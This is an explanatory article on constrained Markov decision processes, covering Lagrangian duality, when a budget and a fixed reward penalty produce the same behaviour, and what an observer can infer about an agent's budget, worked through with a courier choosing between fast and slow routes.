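# Constraints and reward penalties in constrained Markov decision processes: Lagrangian duality and the inference of budgets

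## What are rewards, costs and budgets in a constrained Markov decision process?

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of decisions to collect reward while keeping another quantity, the cost, within a budget. It extends the ordinary Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model in reinforcement learning, in which only reward matters. Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) describes a controller with several aims, such as short delays and high throughput. In machine learning, CMDPs are mostly used for safety, with reward measuring how well a system does its task and cost measuring the harm it does along the way. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists applications including robots, self-driving cars, health care, and tuning language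 models to be helpful without being harmful.

An agent may limit a harmful act because a budget forbids more of it, or because each instance incurs a penalty that reduces its reward. In a single environment, the two can produce the same behavior, which makes it harder to infer an agent's rules by watching it.

### The model and a courier

An MDP consists of states, actions and a transition law. At each step $t$ the agent is in a state $s_t$ and picks an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $r(s_t,a_t)$, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t,a_t)$. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each action a probability in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. A CMDP adds a second number to every state and action, the cost $c(s,a)$, and a budget $b$. The agent's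 problem is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over all the runs that the policy can produce. A problem may have several costs, each with its own budget. Cost appears only in the limit and never in the objective, so an agent that is under budget has no reason to reduce its cost further.

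A budget can limit either a discounted total or a weighted average per step. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses the average, which it gets by multiplying the discounted sums of rewards and costs by $1-\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a total budget of 25 becomes 0.25 per step. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses the same symbol for the budget in both versions, so readers have to rescale the number when they move from one to the other.

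For example, a courier might choose on each trip between a fast route, with reward 10 and cost 1, and a slow route, with reward 6 and cost 0. The cost might count trips past a school on the fast route. The budget is an average cost of 0.25 per trip. Each trip starts afresh, so discounting makes no difference and all figures are averages per trip. If the courier takes the fast route on a share $p$ of trips, the average reward is $10p + 6(1-p) = 6 + 4p$ and the average cost is $p$. Reward rises with $p$, so the best choice is the largest share that the budget allows. The courier therefore takes the fast route on 25% of trips and earns an average reward of 7. Without the budget, the courier would always take the fast route and earn 10. If the courier had to take the same route on every trip, only the slow route would meet the budget, and the reward would be 6.

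### Occupancy measures and the linear program

With one state and two actions, a line of algebra is enough. In larger problems expected reward is an awkward function of the policy, because the probability of an action now multiplies the probabilities of everything after it. The usual remedy is to change variables. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that it spends on each state-action pair:

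$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \, \Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

The weights $\gamma^t$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the factor in front makes the shares add up to one. Now take the expected reward at step $t$, which is the sum over all pairs of the probability of the pair times its reward. Weight it by $\gamma^t$, add over all steps, and swap the order of the two sums. The result is

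$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

The same steps work for cost, so reward and cost are both linear in the occupancy measure. If the share of time spent on a state-action pair doubles, its contributions to reward and cost also double.

Not every set of shares is achievable, since an agent can only be where the transition law takes it. If $\nu_0$ is the distribution of the first state, the achievable shares are the non-negative solutions of one balance equation per state:

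$$\sum_a \mu(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a').$$

The balance equations require the time spent in a state to equal the share that begins there plus the share that flows in from elsewhere. Any solution to them defines a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. Solving the CMDP therefore means choosing non-negative numbers $\mu(s,a)$ that maximise $\sum \mu r$ subject to the balance equations and to $\sum \mu c \le b$, with $b$ now measured per step. This is a linear program, which computers routinely solve at large scale. A blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, goes through the proof that the change of variables loses no generality, because for any policy, even one that depends on the whole history, some policy that depends only on the current state has the same occupancy measure.

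For the courier, the occupancy measure is the pair $(p, 1-p)$, and the achievable pairs form a line segment whose ends are "always fast" and "always slow". A linear objective reaches its maximum at an end, which is why an ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that does not randomise. The budget cuts the segment at $p = 0.25$, creating a new end that mixes fast and slow. Larger problems behave similarly. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that with $M$ constraints there is an optimal policy that uses at most $M$ more actions than a non-randomised policy does. With one constraint, as here, the policy randomises in at most one state, between two actions.

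When a budget limits average cost, the best action in one state can depend on how often the agent starts in another, which never happens in an ordinary MDP. The blog post shows this with a two-state example, restated here in terms of cost. An agent that starts on the left can stay there, for reward 0 and cost 0, or move right, for reward 1 and cost 1. An agent that starts on the right receives reward 1 and cost −1. Only the first step counts, and the average cost over all runs must not exceed the budget of zero. If half of all runs start on the left, the agent can move right in every one of them, because the costs of 1 and −1 cancel. If three quarters start on the left, it can move right in only a third of those runs.

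The linear program requires reward and cost to share one discount factor. The blog post cites a result by Eugene Feinberg (2000) that when there are many constraints with different discount factors, even checking whether any policy meets them is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known or expected. Policies must also be allowed to randomise. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, notes that without randomisation the problem is NP-hard even with a single constraint.

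### Averages, single runs and probabilities

The courier incurs a cost of 1 on some trips, which is four times the budget, but breaks no rule because the budget limits only the average cost. Other limits would forbid this. If each trip is a run with total cost $C$, three common kinds of limit lead to different behavior.

| What the limit governs | Condition | Courier's best policy |
|---|---|---|
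| Expected cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 0.25$ | Fast on 25% of trips, earns 7 |
| Cost of every run | $\Pr(C \le 0.25) = 1$ | Never fast, earns 6 |
| Probability of a violation | $\Pr(C > 0.25) \le 0.1$ | Fast on 10% of trips, earns 6.4 |

A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. If the permitted probability were 0.25, the chance constraint would agree with the limit on expected cost, but only because the courier's cost is always 0 or 1. Suppose instead that the fast route has a cost of 0 on 99 trips out of 100 and a cost of 25 on the remaining one. Its expected cost is 0.25, so the courier may take it every time, even though one trip in a hundred has a cost 100 times the budget. Lu and Yi (2026) criticize expected-cost limits for this reason in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, with overloads and failures in mind. The chance constraint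 in the table would not help here, because the 1% risk is well within its 10% limit and the constraint does not depend on the size of a violation.

If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, an expected-cost budget of $\delta$ guarantees a violation probability of at most $\delta$, as Wachi and colleagues show. Any run that is ever unsafe has a total cost of at least 1, so the probability of ever being unsafe cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds the same guarantee into the cost function. Over $T+1$ steps, it assigns a cost of $1 - \delta/(T+1)$ to each unsafe state and $-\delta/(T+1)$ to each safe one, so the total is the number of unsafe steps minus $\delta$, and its expectation must not exceed zero. Discounting weakens the guarantee by an amount that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1. A violation probability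 of at most $\delta$ does not, however, guarantee an expected cost of at most $\delta$. For example, an agent that enters the unsafe region on 1% of runs and stays there for ten steps satisfies a 1% probability limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.1, which exceeds a budget of 0.01.

In that construction, a budget of zero does not rule out unsafe states, because safe states earn credit that can offset their cost. When costs cannot be negative, a budget of zero is a hard constraint. A non-negative quantity whose average is zero must be zero with probability one, so limiting the average cost to zero also limits the cost of every run to zero. A positive budget gives a soft constraint, which lets an agent incur costs as long as it does so rarely enough.

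The stricter limits are also harder to compute with, because the occupancy measure does not determine whether a policy meets them. For example, suppose two couriers each make four trips a week with a weekly budget of 1. One takes the fast route on exactly one trip, picked at random. The other takes it on all four trips with probability one quarter, and otherwise not at all. Each has a 25% chance of taking the fast route on any trip, so their occupancy measures are identical. But the first never overspends, while the second spends 4 in a quarter of all weeks. An agent can respect such limits by treating the unspent budget as part of its state, and Lu and Yi use this method to compute violation probabilities step by step. According to McMahan, limits on expected cost are the only kind discussed here for which an optimal randomised policy can be computed in polynomial time. The other kinds are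 NP-hard, though his algorithm finds a near-optimal policy if it may exceed the budget slightly. The duality argument that connects limits with penalties relies on linearity, so it applies to limits on expected cost.

### From behaviour back to motives

The inverse problem starts from observed behaviour instead of a known reward, cost and budget, and real behaviour is rarely exactly optimal. Researchers commonly allow for this with entropy regularisation, which adds a bonus for randomness, $\beta H(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$, to the objective, where $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that the optimal policy is then unique and that, provided the constraints leave some room, every action keeps a positive probability. With $\beta = 1$ and no budget, the courier would take the fast route on about 98% of trips instead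 of all of them. With the budget, the share is still 25%, because the sum of reward and bonus is still increasing with the share of fast trips at that point. Liu and colleagues interpret the bonus as a model of bounded rationality, the tendency of people to settle for decisions that are good enough.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) takes an environment (its states, actions and transition law) and an expert's demonstrations, and returns a reward function under which the expert's behaviour is optimal. A reward describes the task separately from the environment, so one might learn it in one environment and use it in another. However, many rewards fit the same demonstrations. A constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any demonstrations but gives no information about the task. Potential shaping, a family of changes to the reward that preserve the environment's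 optimal policies, produces infinitely many more candidates. Standard IRL has no budget, so any constraint on the expert has to be represented in the reward.

Constraint inference usually takes the reward as given too, and returns a cost function, a budget or both. It infers these from the reward that the expert passed up. Liu and colleagues illustrate the usual procedure with a grid. The algorithm first computes the best unconstrained path, which runs straight to the goal. The expert took a detour, so the algorithm marks the cells that the expert avoided as forbidden and computes a new path, repeating this until the computed path matches the demonstration. The answer is again not unique, because the expert also avoided cells it had no use for. A common rule is to prefer the smallest set of forbidden cells that explains the detour. The budget is often an input. In *Learning Neural Control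 Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025), for instance, the user sets the budget and the algorithm learns only the cost.

Suppose an observer knows that the courier's two routes have rewards of 10 and 6, and sees the courier take the fast route on 25% of trips. On the other 75%, the courier gives up 4 units of reward. A budget of 0.25 would explain this. A penalty of 4 for each fast trip would also explain it, because both routes would then have a net reward of 6 and the courier would do equally well with any share of fast trips, including 25%. The observer cannot tell from these trips whether the courier is obeying a limit or responding to a penalty, and a longer record of the same trips would only give a more precise estimate of the 25%.

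## Why does fixing the Lagrange multiplier turn a constraint into a reward penalty?

A penalty of 4 per fast trip explained the courier's behaviour as well as a budget of 0.25 did. The figure of 4 comes from Lagrangian duality, a general method in optimisation for replacing a limit with a price. Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected total reward of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ for its expected total cost. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ is a price per unit of cost, and the Lagrangian puts reward, price and budget into one expression:

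$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(b - J_c(\pi)\big).$$

The bracket is the unspent part of the budget. A policy gains $\lambda$ for every unit it leaves unspent and loses $\lambda$ for every unit it overspends. Overspending, which the original problem forbids, now merely costs reward. Collecting the terms that depend on the policy gives

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\, c(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big] + \lambda b.$$

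For a fixed $\lambda$, the term $\lambda b$ is the same for every policy, so it cannot change which policy is best. The rest of the Lagrangian is the objective of an ordinary MDP with the same states, actions and transition law, and reward $r - \lambda c$. The budget matters only for choosing $\lambda$, so an agent that solves this MDP does not need to know the budget, or even that there is one.

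Some formulations spread the constant over the steps. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) uses a reward that amounts to $r - \lambda(c - b)$ at each step, with $b$ measured per step. The agent collects the extra $\lambda b$ whatever it does, so its best policy stays the same. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) proves a similar result for choosing experiments that cost money. With the right multiplier, the objective for an expected budget and the objective for a charge per sample differ only by a constant.

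The multiplier is an exchange rate, in units of reward per unit of cost, while a budget is in the units of the quantity it limits. Doubling every cost figure doubles the matching budget and halves the multiplier. Switching from discounted totals to averages per step rescales the budget but leaves the multiplier unchanged. In *Position*, Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue against fixed penalties in deep learning, partly because an exchange rate does not specify what level the constrained quantity will reach. In their example, at least half of a neural network's parameters had to be zero, and a bisection search over penalties had to solve the problem seven times before it came within one percentage point of that target.

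Going from a penalty to a budget is easy. Suppose that $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the reward $r - \lambda c$ and that its expected cost turns out to be $k$. Every other policy $\pi$ then satisfies

$$J_r(\pi) \le J_r(\hat\pi) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - k\big).$$

If the cost of $\pi$ is at most $k$, the last term is zero or negative, so $\pi$ gets no more reward than $\hat\pi$. This makes $\hat\pi$ optimal for the CMDP with budget $k$. The argument needs no assumptions about the environment, so an observer can always describe an agent that responds to a penalty as one that obeys a budget equal to the cost it incurs. Going from a budget to a penalty is harder, because a suitable $\lambda$ might not exist.

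### The dual function

For a policy that keeps to the budget, the bracket in the Lagrangian is zero or positive, so $L(\pi,\lambda)$ is at least $J_r(\pi)$. Let $V(b)$ be the best reward that any policy can earn within budget $b$. Maximising the Lagrangian over all policies, including those that overspend, gives the dual function

$$g(\lambda) = \max_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) \ge V(b).$$

This inequality, called weak duality, holds for every $\lambda \ge 0$, so every penalty gives an upper bound on the reward the constrained agent can get. The dual problem is to find the penalty with the lowest bound. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that $g$ is a maximum of functions that are linear in $\lambda$. It is therefore convex, and minimizing it is a convex problem even when the original problem is not.

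For the courier, with a share $p$ of fast trips and a budget of 0.25, the Lagrangian is

$$L(p,\lambda) = 6 + 4p + \lambda(0.25 - p) = 6 + 0.25\lambda + (4-\lambda)\,p.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 4, the coefficient of $p$ is positive, so the courier does best by always taking the fast route, and $g(\lambda) = 10 - 0.75\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 4, the courier does best by always taking the slow route, and $g(\lambda) = 6 + 0.25\lambda$.

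| Penalty $\lambda$ | Best share of fast trips | Dual function $g(\lambda)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 2 | 100% | 8.5 |
| 4 | any share | 7 |
| 5 | 0% | 7.25 |
| 8 | 0% | 8 |

The lowest bound is 7, at $\lambda = 4$, and 7 is also what the courier earns under the budget. When the minimum of the dual function equals $V(b)$, strong duality holds, and the minimising penalty is the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Any other penalty gives a bound that is too high. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026), on deciding which measurements to take before making a prediction, gives the excess as $g(\lambda) - g(\lambda^*)$. For the courier, the excess is 0.25 at a penalty of 5 and 1.5 at a penalty of 2.

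### Why there is no duality gap

Strong duality can fail, for example if the courier must take the same route on every trip. Only two policies then remain, "always fast" and "always slow". The dual function does not change, because one of those two policies already attained its value at every $\lambda$, so its minimum is still 7. But the only policy within the budget is "always slow", which earns 6, so there is a duality gap of 1.

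Allowing the courier to randomise closes the gap, because the courier can then reach every point between the two extremes. The standard theorem on strong duality applies to convex problems, where averaging two solutions gives a solution whose value is at least the average of their values. A CMDP is not convex when its variables are the probabilities of actions. Take a two-step task that gives a reward of 1 for going right twice and nothing otherwise. Always going right gets a reward of 1, and always going left gets 0. Averaging the action probabilities of these two policies gives a policy that goes right with probability one half at each step. Its expected reward is 1/4, which is less than the average of 1/2.

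A better way to average the two policies is to toss one coin at the start, then follow "always right" for the whole run on heads and "always left" on tails. This earns 1/2, and its occupancy measure is the average of the other two. The combined policy depends on remembering the coin toss, but any policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some policy without memory. Here, the policy without memory goes right with probability one half at the first step, and if it went right then, it goes right with certainty at the second. The average of any two occupancy measures is likewise the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward and cost are also the averages of the original two.

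Now plot every policy as a point, with its cost on the horizontal axis and its reward on the vertical axis. Since averages of achievable points are achievable, the points form a convex set. For the courier, the set is the line segment from cost 0 and reward 6 to cost 1 and reward 10. The curve $V(b)$ runs along the upper edge of the set and becomes level once extra budget is of no use. It is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. At any point of a concave curve, some straight line touches the curve there and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call the slope of that line $\lambda$. It cannot be negative, because a larger budget never lowers the best reward. Every policy lies on or below the line, so

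$$J_r(\pi) \le V(b) + \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big) \quad\text{for every } \pi.$$

Moving the last term to the left gives $L(\pi,\lambda) \le V(b)$ for every policy $\pi$, so $g(\lambda) \le V(b)$. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality. Therefore $g(\lambda) = V(b)$, and the slope of the line is an optimal multiplier.

The argument fails if the only line that touches the curve at budget $b$ is vertical, because a vertical line has no finite slope. This can happen only at the left end of the curve, where $b$ is the lowest cost any policy can achieve. Slater's condition excludes that case by requiring a policy whose cost is strictly below the budget. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* and the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) both use it for this purpose in their proofs. The courier example satisfies the condition, since the slow route costs 0 and the budget is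 0.25.

The condition also limits the size of the multiplier. If some policy $\tilde\pi$ leaves a margin of $\xi$ below the budget, then $V(b) = g(\lambda^*) \ge J_r(\tilde\pi) + \lambda^*\xi$, and therefore

$$\lambda^* \le \frac{V(b) - J_r(\tilde\pi)}{\xi}.$$

"Always slow" earns 6 and leaves a margin of 0.25, so the courier's multiplier is at most $(7-6)/0.25 = 4$, which here is its exact value. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) gives a general upper bound of $1/((1-\gamma)\xi)$ for rewards between 0 and 1, where $\xi$ is the margin. A budget that the agent can barely meet may therefore need a very large penalty.

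Slater's condition is sufficient for strong duality but not always necessary. With finitely many states and actions and no regularisation, the CMDP is a linear program, and a linear program with a finite optimum has no duality gap. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proves strong duality without the condition for a class of long-run average problems, and assumes it only to bound the multiplier. A hard constraint never satisfies the condition, because no policy can have a cost below zero.

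Altman proves strong duality for CMDPs in his textbook, using the linear program over occupancy measures. Paternain and colleagues prove it for continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. They also consider the case where a neural network represents the policy and may not be able to represent the best one. If the network can match the action probabilities of any policy to within $\varepsilon$ in every state, the occupancy measures differ by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, and the duality gap shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does. The bound is loose for patient agents. With $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, an error of 0.001 in the action probabilities can produce an error of 0.1 in the occupancy measure.

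Policies that never randomise can also fill in the points between the extremes if the environment is random enough. Rozada and colleagues show that there is no gap for such policies when no single state ever has positive probability. For example, if the courier sees the exact temperature before each trip, he can use exactly the budget of 0.25 without flipping a coin by taking the fast route only on the coldest quarter of days.

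Other changes to the problem do create a duality gap. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* notes that its duality result applies to expected cost, and that a limit on every run can leave the agent with less reward. If every trip must stay within 0.25, for example, the courier earns 6, but the lowest dual bound is still 7. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) considers agents that do not know the transition law and must keep to the budget under the worst of several candidates. Each policy may have a different worst case, so averaging two policies no longer averages their rewards and costs, and strong duality can fail.

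### Slack budgets and the price of a binding one

Strong duality also determines when the penalty is zero. Let $\pi^*$ be an optimal policy for the constrained problem. Then

$$V(b) = g(\lambda^*) \ge J_r(\pi^*) + \lambda^*\big(b - J_c(\pi^*)\big) \ge J_r(\pi^*) = V(b).$$

The first and last terms are the same, so both inequalities must be equalities, and

$$\lambda^*\big(b - J_c(\pi^*)\big) = 0.$$

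Complementary slackness means that the multiplier is zero if the optimal policy leaves some of the budget unused. If the multiplier is positive, the policy uses the whole budget, which later makes it possible to estimate a budget from how much an expert uses. With a budget of 1.2, for instance, the courier would take the fast route every time and use only 1, so the multiplier would be zero.

*Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) proposes a test for when the multiplier is positive, given that some policy stays strictly under the budget. Under this test, the multiplier is zero if always picking the highest-cost action stays within the budget, and positive otherwise. The second half of the test fails when the highest-cost action is also a poor one. Suppose the courier could also use a toll road with reward 2 and cost 5. Always using it would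 exceed a budget of 2, but the best policy is still "always fast", which costs 1, so the multiplier is zero. A more reliable test is whether the highest-reward policy (or the lowest-cost one, if several tie) exceeds the budget.

A positive multiplier measures how much reward the budget is costing the agent at the margin. The touching line from the proof has slope $\lambda^*$ and lies on or above the whole curve, so for any other budget $b'$,

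$$V(b') \le V(b) + \lambda^*(b' - b).$$

*Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2021) uses this property of the optimal multiplier to study how the best reward varies with the budget. Where the curve $V(b)$ is smooth, the line is its tangent and the multiplier is its slope, $\lambda^* = V'(b)$. For the courier, $V(b) = 6 + 4b$ for budgets between 0 and 1, so the slope is 4. Raising the budget by 0.01 allows one more fast trip in every hundred, which increases the total reward for those hundred trips by 4, or 0.04 per trip.

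Economists call this slope a shadow price, the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) describes a large multiplier as a sign that the constraint greatly limits reward. *CLAUSE* (2025) applies the idea to a system that answers questions by searching a network of facts, with separate budgets for the connections it explores, the steps it takes and the text it processes. The multiplier on steps is the gain in accuracy from allowing one more step on average. With several budgets, the agent's reward is $r - \sum_k \lambda_k c_k$, and each multiplier is the slope with respect to its own budget.

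### When the two problems have the same solution

Strong duality is a statement about values, and equal values do not guarantee equal behaviour. The equalities behind complementary slackness show that $\pi^*$ attains the maximum of the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, so it is also optimal for the reward $r - \lambda^* c$. Other policies may be optimal for that reward as well. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state the relationship as a containment: every constrained optimum is a penalised optimum, and the two sets coincide when the penalised problem has only one optimal policy. The courier's does not, since every share of fast trips is optimal at $\lambda = 4$, including shares that overspend. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a counterexample of the same shape, with rewards of 0 and 1 and a limit of 3/4 on the better action. (They report the optimal dual value as 1/2, but their own formula gives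 3/4.)

Their Proposition 3.4 removes the ambiguity by adding regularisation. Let $f(\mu)$ be a strictly convex function of the occupancy measure, such as the negative of the entropy bonus. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the set of occupancy measures that satisfy the balance equations, and $\mathcal{F}$ the subset that also keeps to the budget. If Slater's condition holds, there is a multiplier $\lambda^* \ge 0$ such that

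$$\arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{F}}\Big\{\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) - f(\mu)\Big\} = \arg\max_{\mu\in\mathcal{M}}\Big\{\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,\big(r(s,a) - \lambda^* c(s,a)\big) - f(\mu)\Big\}.$$

The left side is the constrained problem and the right side is an ordinary regularised MDP with a penalty. The proof adds one step to the argument above. The constrained optimum maximises the Lagrangian at $\lambda^*$, and subtracting a strictly convex function makes the Lagrangian strictly concave in $\mu$. The Lagrangian therefore has at most one maximiser, so the constrained optimum is the only solution of the penalised problem. The proposition also covers several constraints, with one multiplier for each.

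For the courier, take an entropy weight of $\beta = 1$. The objective is now $6 + 4p + H(p)$, where $H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$. With a penalty $\lambda$ and no budget, the derivative with respect to $p$ is zero when

$$4 - \lambda + \ln\frac{1-p}{p} = 0.$$

Setting $p = 0.25$ gives $\lambda^* = 4 + \ln 3 \approx 5.10$. This penalty lowers the net reward of the fast route to about 4.90, against 6 for the slow one. Under entropy regularisation, an agent in a single-state problem chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{\text{net reward}/\beta}$. The ratio of fast to slow trips is therefore $e^{-\ln 3} = 1/3$, so the courier takes the fast route on exactly 25% of trips, even though no budget is imposed. A penalty of 4 would make the two routes equally rewarding, and the entropy bonus would then favour an even split. The additional $\ln 3$ lowers the fast route's share from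 50% to 25%. For a general entropy weight $\beta$, the multiplier is $4 + \beta\ln 3$, which approaches 4 as $\beta$ approaches 0.

Regularisation also smooths the dual function. The courier's dual function becomes $6 + 0.25\lambda + \ln(1 + e^{4-\lambda})$, which replaces the sharp corner at $\lambda = 4$ with a curve whose only minimum is at $\lambda = 5.10$. Ying, Ding and Lavaei (2021), in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*, prove that this smoothing occurs in general if the agent explores the state space enough. Each $\lambda$ then has a single optimal policy, which makes the dual function differentiable.

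A smooth dual function makes the multiplier easy to find by trial and correction. One starts with any $\lambda$, solves the penalised problem, and compares the resulting cost with the budget:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big\{0,\; \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - b)\big\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises when the policy overspends and falls when it underspends. With entropy weight 1 and $\eta = 4$, the courier's penalties are 0, 2.93, 4.91, 5.06 and 5.09, and the share of fast trips falls from 98% to about 25%. Ramirez and colleagues describe a fixed penalty as the special case with a step size of zero, where no correction ever takes place.

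### When the multiplier and the budget carry the same information

The shape of the curve $V(b)$ determines whether an observer who knows the reward, the cost and the transition law can calculate the budget from the multiplier, or the multiplier from the budget.

If the curve is smooth and strictly concave wherever the budget binds, each budget has one slope that no other budget shares, so the multiplier and the budget determine each other. For the courier with entropy weight 1, $\lambda = 4 + \ln\frac{1-b}{b}$, so $b = 1/(1 + e^{\lambda - 4})$. These formulas hold up to a budget of about 0.98, the share of fast trips the courier would choose without a limit. For larger budgets the multiplier is zero, so we can infer only that the budget is slack.

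On a straight stretch of the curve, many budgets share one multiplier. Without entropy, the courier's multiplier is 4 for every budget strictly between 0 and 1, so knowing it says nothing about where in that range the budget lies. A small amount of entropy solves this problem in theory more than in practice:

| Budget | $\lambda^*$ with $\beta = 1$ | $\lambda^*$ with $\beta = 0.1$ | $\lambda^*$ without entropy |
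|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 6.20 | 4.22 | 4 |
| 0.25 | 5.10 | 4.11 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4 |
| 0.90 | 1.80 | 3.78 | 4 |

With $\beta = 0.1$, each budget still has its own multiplier, but the multipliers are close together. An observer who underestimates the penalty for a budget of 0.25 by 0.1 would infer a budget of about 0.48. With $\beta = 1$, the same error would give about 0.27. The closer the agent is to maximising reward alone, the more precisely an observer has to know the penalty to work out the budget.

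At a kink, by contrast, many penalties correspond to the same budget. Suppose the courier, again without entropy, also has a middle route with reward 9 and cost 0.25. The curve now rises from 6 to 9 with slope 12, bends at a budget of 0.25, and continues to 10 with slope 4/3. At the bend, the best policy is to take the middle route every time, and any penalty strictly between 4/3 and 12 makes that policy the only optimal one. In general, any slope between those on the two sides of a kink can serve as a multiplier, a rule that *In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (2026) uses in a different constrained problem. We can therefore infer the budget of 0.25 from a penalty of 5, but we can't infer the penalty from the budget.

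At a kink, the multiplier can also overstate the value of extra budget. Here an extra 0.01 of budget increases the reward by about 0.013, whereas a multiplier of 12 would imply an increase of 0.12. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) shows that every multiplier at a kink is an upper bound on the gain per unit of extra budget, and recommends using the smallest. Kinks and straight segments are normal in finite CMDPs without regularisation, because the optimal value of a linear program is a piecewise linear function of its budget.

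With several constraints, the multipliers can be ambiguous even when the regularised policy is unique. Suppose two authorities each limit the courier's fast trips to 25%. With entropy weight 1, any two non-negative penalties that add up to 5.10 produce the same behaviour. The courier's trips determine the total penalty, but not how it is split between the two rules.

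## When can no fixed penalty reproduce the constrained behaviour?

With an entropy weight of 1, a fixed penalty of 5.10 makes the courier take the fast route on exactly 25% of trips, just as a budget of 0.25 does. This match depends on the entropy bonus, a budget above zero and a limit on average cost. If any of these is missing, there may be no fixed penalty that reproduces the constrained behaviour.

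### Ties at the optimal multiplier

Without an entropy term, the courier always takes the fast route at a penalty of 3.99 and never takes it at 4.01. At exactly 4, every share of fast-route trips is equally good, so the courier may choose 25% but has no reason to prefer it, as it would under the budget.

A courier facing a fixed penalty mixes the two routes only if the penalty is exactly 4, but every budget between 0 and 1 makes the courier mix them. If an observer is sure that the courier places no value on randomness, a steady mixture is therefore evidence for a budget. This argument fails if the courier's objective includes an entropy term, because every penalty then produces some mixture.

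Csaba Szepesvári turns the tie into a general argument in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. An ordinary MDP always has an optimal policy that is deterministic. So if every optimal policy for the reward $r - \lambda^* c$ also solved the constrained problem, some deterministic policy would solve it. In his two-state example, where runs that start on the right offset the cost of moving right from the left, no deterministic policy does. If a share $w \geq 1/2$ of runs starts on the left, the best policy for the constrained problem moves right in a share $(1-w)/w$ of those runs. Under a penalty, moving right has a net reward of $1-\lambda$, against 0 for staying, so the agent always moves if $\lambda$ is below 1, never moves if it is above 1, and is indifferent at 1. The optimal multiplier is 1 for every $w$ between one half and 1, while the share of left-starting runs that should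 move right falls from 1 to 0 over that range.

Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the optimal multiplier can successfully merge several objectives into one number. He compares it to rock-paper-scissors. If Alice knows that Bob plays each move a third of the time, all her strategies have the same expected winnings. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper. Only the even mixture gives him no reason to change. Likewise, a policy that is optimal at $\lambda^*$ solves the constrained problem only if $\lambda^*$ would also remain the right multiplier for that policy.

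Such ties occur on every straight stretch of the curve $V(b)$, where many budgets share one multiplier. If the budget falls exactly on a kink, as it does for the courier's middle route, a fixed penalty can avoid the tie.

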